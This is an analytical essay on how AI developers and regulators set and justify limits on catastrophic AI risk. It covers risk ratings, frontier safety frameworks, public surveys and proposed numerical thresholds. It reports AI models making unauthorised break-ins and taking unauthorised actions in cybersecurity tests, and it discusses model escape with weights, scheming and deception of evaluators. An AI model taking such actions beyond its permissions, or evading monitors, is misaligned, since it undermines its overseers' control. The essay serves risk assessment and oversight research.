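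For irreversible threats, such as a model escaping with its own weights, Anthropic relies more on early detection and on stopping the model before it does harm. Yet it concludes that harm from both reversible and irreversible threats is "likely to be mitigated". "Likely" may be good enough when a company can correct its mistakes, but for an irreversible escape, the reader needs to know whether it means 70% or 99.9%.

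### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk ratings have no strict numerical definition. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that "very low but not negligible" originally meant that the models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This definition relies on the word "significant", which is also unquantified. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", so "very low" has covered more than one level of risk.

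In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of the break-ins that followed a configuration error. It also describes a test in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. In a later model report, Anthropic again attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty".

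Mowshowitz writes that Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed the three break-ins only during a later review. At about one break-in per 47,000 runs, the behaviour looks rare, but for a safety case that relies on monitoring, the delay in noticing is more worrying than the rate.

Raising a risk rating because of doubt is right if doubt counts as risk, but a single label then combines how dangerous Anthropic thinks the models are with how sure it is. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell which has changed, or whether better evidence might bring the rating back down. Mowshowitz also notes that the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could not have been "very low". He is inclined to call it "medium".

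An outside review by METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR knew from its own research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate dangerously before it was fully automated.

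Reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only such a report can find gaps in its argument, but they would struggle to discover evidence the company had overlooked. METR's review of the research section drew on much more private data.

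### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a severe risk without safeguards. Its evaluators use an alert threshold below each level to warn the company before a model reaches it. The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If abilities double every four months and the company tests every two, a model could become 1.4 times as capable between tests, so an alert at 90% of the critical level would come too late. This margin covers only progress between tests, and it would have to be wider if a test missed half of the model's abilities.

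xAI, now SpaceXAI, took the most numerical approach. In its August 2025 risk management framework, it required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also set a limit of 1 in 2 on the rate of dishonest answers in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

A limit of this kind is easy to verify. If a model refuses 59 independent queries in a row, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its answer rate is below 5%. Nuclear engineers need 59 clean simulations for the 95/95 rule for the same reason. If the model answers 20 out of 1,000 queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its answer rate is about 2.9%. The company could easily raise its confidence to 99.9% with more queries of the same type.

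But this is very weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. An attacker who can keep trying, with an independent 5% chance each time, has a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 99% chance within 90. A plan that needs ten different answers would take about 200 queries on average. Repetition helps less if the model consistently refuses the same questions, but then it may consistently answer others, and the attacker needs only one of those answers to contain the missing step.

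To calculate the risk from the answer rate, the company would also have to estimate how many people will try, how many attempts they can make before it bans them, whether the answers are correct and whether the attackers can carry out the rest of the plan. A 5% answer rate could be harmless if the answers were useless, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 could be intolerable if the model received millions of requests and one answer were enough to start a pandemic.

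### The missing confidence level

The table compares the documents by the numbers a reviewer would need.

| Document | Harm covered | Trigger | Safety margin | Failure probability | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Systemic risks, with no minimum toll | Measurable tiers, usually of capability | Required, but no set size | None | None |
| California and New York laws | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Thresholds chosen by the developer | None | None | None |
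| OpenAI, May 2026 | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Three tiers for most risks | "Appropriate"; may treat a threshold as crossed if it can't rule this out | None | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential or globally destabilising harm | Four capability or usage thresholds | No set size | None | None; asks for a "strong argument" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | Critical capability levels | Earlier alert thresholds | None | None |
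| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Model uniquely enables a threat scenario | None | None | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Misuse and loss of control | Results on benchmarks | None | Below 1 in 20 per restricted query | None |

xAI's figure is a limit on refusals that fail, so even the one filled cell in the fifth column doesn't limit the chance of a catastrophe. No document sets one confidence level for repeated failures and another for a single irreversible one.

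OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives priority to severe harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so risks that nobody could correct afterwards get more scrutiny before release. In its newer framework, OpenAI says that monitoring after release may be the best way to handle harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns. Monitoring works if staff can notice and stop the campaigns while the damage is small, but it would work less well for a campaign that decided an election before anyone detected it.

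Anthropic demands stricter evidence as models become more capable. This is similar to demanding stricter evidence for irreversible harms, but greater capability doesn't necessarily make harm less reversible. A highly capable model may make thousands of small, correctable mistakes, while a weaker one may reveal the last step in making a pathogen. Anthropic's demand is partly a response to the ability of capable models to deceive their evaluators, which affects claims about both correctable and irreversible harms.

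The code by Samwald and colleagues comes closest to linking safeguards to whether a company can reverse its decision. It requires safeguards to suit the way a developer releases a model, and its examples include expanding access gradually and initially withholding the weights. A developer could therefore justify a small margin for a limited service that it can shut down, and a much larger one before it publishes the same model's weights. The code does not require the larger margin, so the AI Office would have to ask for it case by case.

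## Surveys and proposed limits for catastrophic AI risk

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly avoided saying how much catastrophic risk is too much, so a regulator might ask the public instead. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have asked people whether they would rather prevent one large accident or many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Most of these studies found no preference for preventing the large accident, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

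### One large accident or many small ones

Risk analysts have often proposed that the harm to society from an accident with N deaths is proportional to N^α. If α is 1, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 100 accidents with one death each. Many analysts thought one large accident was worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, which would put α above 1. If α were 1.5, the accident with 100 deaths would be as bad as 1,000 accidents with one death each.

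In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) found too little support for any formula of this kind. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though choosing the large accidents would have reduced expected deaths by 10%. They also argued that an accident matters as a signal of future trouble, which a count of deaths leaves out. By that reasoning, a death caused by a flaw shared by millions of copies of an AI model is more alarming than one caused by a single worn brake.

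*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies that asked people to make choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people mostly accepted a greater chance of many deaths at once when the average toll was the same. Three results pointed the other way and three were mixed. For one of the 13, researchers asked 222 people about 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. 67% thought separate accidents with that total toll were worse than a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. Members of the Swedish public also preferred to prevent frequent traffic accidents with one death each. Swedish public administrators were divided, with roughly 40% on each side and 20% undecided.

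*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) tested whether the public wants officials to give large accidents extra weight. Its choice experiment on road safety estimated α at 0.84, which would make one accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 separate deaths. But the experiment involved only one to six deaths a year, so it is weak evidence about an accident that kills 100 people, let alone a million.

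The count of 13 results to three also overstates the case, because some of the experiments mostly measured something else. In one, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with an independent 10% chance of dying. Giving half the islanders a double dose and the rest nothing would leave them with risks of 5% and 15% respectively. Both plans lead to ten expected deaths. All but one person chose equal doses, which counts as accepting catastrophe because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the variance is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal doses, a difference nobody would notice, so the participants were probably choosing the fairer plan.

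Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. In an example closer to the opening one, Sunstein compares three problems that each cause 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. He would prioritize the first, because he thinks losing two thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He also worries that officials would often put that problem last, because people tend to neglect very unlikely harms.

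### Why the answers change with the wording

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the programmes were described by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain option, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programmes were described by the number who would die. In James Druckman's 2001 version, 68% chose the certain option when they read only about lives saved, 23% when they read only about deaths, and 43% when they read about both. A regulator could therefore find a majority for either policy by changing the description.

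Even similar questions can produce opposite results. In the 1982 study *Equity and Public Risk*, 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others than give each of the 100 an independent 1 in 100 chance of dying. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to spread the risk.

Aversion to catastrophes also depends on the type of accident. A study of power generation found strong aversion to nuclear catastrophes, whereas Rheinberger found none for road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents and feel they have little control over them. They also discuss "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death affects people less as the total rises. Some of Rheinberger's participants explained that they would hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but considered a rare large one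 a matter of chance. Chance is a weak excuse for an AI developer who knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

People may react differently once they experience a disaster. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues ran seven experiments in which 841 people faced disasters in a simulated world. A single large disaster made participants more eager to leave the affected region than repeated small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. Public support for a lenient limit might therefore disappear after the first catastrophe, when it would be too late to choose a stricter one.

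People also care about what causes a death. Huang and colleagues (2020) cite a choice experiment in which a death caused by a software bug in an automated vehicle counted about four times as much as one caused by a conventional vehicle, and a death caused by hacking counted 5.5 times as much. By the break-even rule, a weight of four would cut the tolerated probability to a quarter. This weight applies to single deaths as well as catastrophes, so it gives no reason to treat the two differently.

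### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Surveys about AI usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how much risk people would accept. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI without prompting, about as many as would mention natural disasters (10%). These answers don't show whether someone would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk from AI in return for medical advances.

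Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

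These figures may not represent the whole field. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because he thought the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an apocalypse. However, *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to study it.

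A 5% chance of catastrophe from AI in general is different from the chance that a particular safety case is wrong. But people who disagree widely about the general risk will need different amounts of evidence before they trust a safety case. When assessors who disagree about whether a model is dangerous see the same test results, they can measure the strength of that evidence by how many times more likely the results would be if the model were safe than if it were dangerous.

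| Initial belief that the model is dangerous | Strength of evidence needed for 99.9% confidence in safety | Confidence after evidence of strength 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.98% |
| 5% | 53 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 999 | 98% |
| 99% | about 99,000 | 35% |

A developer who reports 99.9% confidence needs to say whose confidence it is. If a regulator gives 2% weight to an expert who sees a 5% chance of disaster, that expert's estimate alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the regulator's estimate of the risk, which is all that a 99.9% standard allows. Experts who disagree about repeated small failures would eventually converge as the operating record grew, but they may still disagree about a one-time catastrophe when someone has to decide.

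### Limits that researchers have proposed

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating a risk threshold first, as a probability and severity of harm, and then using it to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack. A simple risk model might assume that ten groups a year will try to misuse the model and that one in 100 will get past its safeguards. The model's help could then raise such a group's chance of success by at most 1 in 1,000:

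10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001

The developer would look for the level of ability at which a model could provide that much help, and require stronger safeguards before a model reached it. If 100 groups were likely to try, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is easier to test than the overall risk, but its accuracy depends on the guesses used to set it.

As long as such estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them automatically. A company that crossed a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests. They favour a larger safety margin for more severe and less reversible harms, but do not propose a specific limit or confidence level.

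Regulators in other industries have set risk limits by studying the risks people already accept, weighing costs and benefits, or, most often, copying other industries. Their limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so a regulator who copies must still choose among very different limits.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants companies to prove that the risk of losing control of AI is below 1 in 100 million per year, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. His limit is a tenth of the level at which British inspectors normally stop seeking improvements for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. Since losing control of AI could be far worse than a nuclear accident, the comparison supports a limit at least that strict, but it doesn't show that anyone could prove they meet it.

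Ryan Greenblatt proposes a much higher figure because he weighs the downsides of delay. He suggests a limit of 0.25% on the total existential risk from an AI company over its lifetime. He would ideally have the whole AI industry share that 0.25% forever, under something like a cap-and-trade scheme for pollution. He calls the figure a guess at the level of risk at which going ahead, without outside pressure, would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views. He is also sympathetic to a limit of 1%.

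Greenblatt compares the deaths from a possible AI catastrophe with the deaths that AI might prevent. About 0.7% of people die each year, and he expects an AI catastrophe to kill slightly less than half of humanity on average. If advanced AI could prevent every death, and a one-year delay would eliminate the risk of catastrophe, then the delay would save lives on balance whenever that risk was above about 1.4%. Counting only deaths before the age of 50, which he puts at about 0.2% a year in developed countries, would lower the break-even point to about 0.4%. He also wants to preserve human control of the future, which is a reason to accept even less risk.

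At Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year, it would take about 250,000 years to use up Greenblatt's 0.25%. Under the conservative bound, a developer who claims that there is no risk at all needs 99.75% confidence in the claim to meet Greenblatt's limit, and 99.999999% to meet Russell's for a single year. For a single claim held with 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.1%, which is 40% of the risk that Greenblatt's limit allows the whole industry for all time and 100,000 times Russell's annual limit.

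Greenblatt doubts that companies could meet even his own limit. He gives them less than a 20% chance of doing so if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. To meet the limit, they would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and show that it was not scheming against them. He thinks there is about a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming would look favourable, and even then he might put the chance of scheming at 3%. The developer would then need further evidence with a strength of about 13 to bring the risk below 0.25%. He thinks a 5% limit would be easier to meet, but would probably still require security that companies are unlikely to achieve in that time.

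### Objections to numerical limits

Critics object that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different kinds of risk. Developers have no historical data on loss of control, and several interacting scenarios may lead to the same harm. A developer could instead give a range for each scenario, but Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to do this in a way that is useful for decisions.

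Setting a capability threshold without numerical risk estimates still involves guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues also criticise capability thresholds because they mostly show that harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack. A company that sets such a threshold without estimating risk still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't see how much. Even a rough risk estimate can justify refusing a system if the estimate is far above the limit.

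Companies might also manipulate their estimates to stay below a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures and that companies use outside assessors. Companies could also divide a risk into stages and have different people estimate the probability of each one. For a biological attack, the stages might be forming the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a total below the limit, but small biases compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five assessors each give 30% where an honest estimate would be 50%, the combined probability falls from 3.1% to 0.24%.

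Outside assessors may also have reasons to please the company. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, regulators who assign auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors would also need enough access to the model, since tests of its outputs alone can miss dangers.

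Another objection is that if a careful developer stops, a reckless one may take its place. Greenblatt largely agrees, and thinks a notably more responsible company often should not pause alone, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from others. But he expects less responsible companies to reason the same way. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its unconditional promise fits his prediction that companies won't stop on their own.

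One response is to judge each model only by the risk it adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth could be about six times as risky as the first. Greenblatt instead counts all the risk a company imposes, even if another company would have caused the same catastrophe. He compares this to three people shooting someone at the same moment, where each has committed murder.

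Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In American aviation, the FAA decides how often catastrophic failures may occur, so no manufacturer can gain an advantage by choosing a looser standard. A common limit for AI would do the same for developers within a regulator's jurisdiction. Developers in other countries could still exceed it, and Greenblatt thinks governments are unlikely to agree on strict enough limits if AI advances within a few years.
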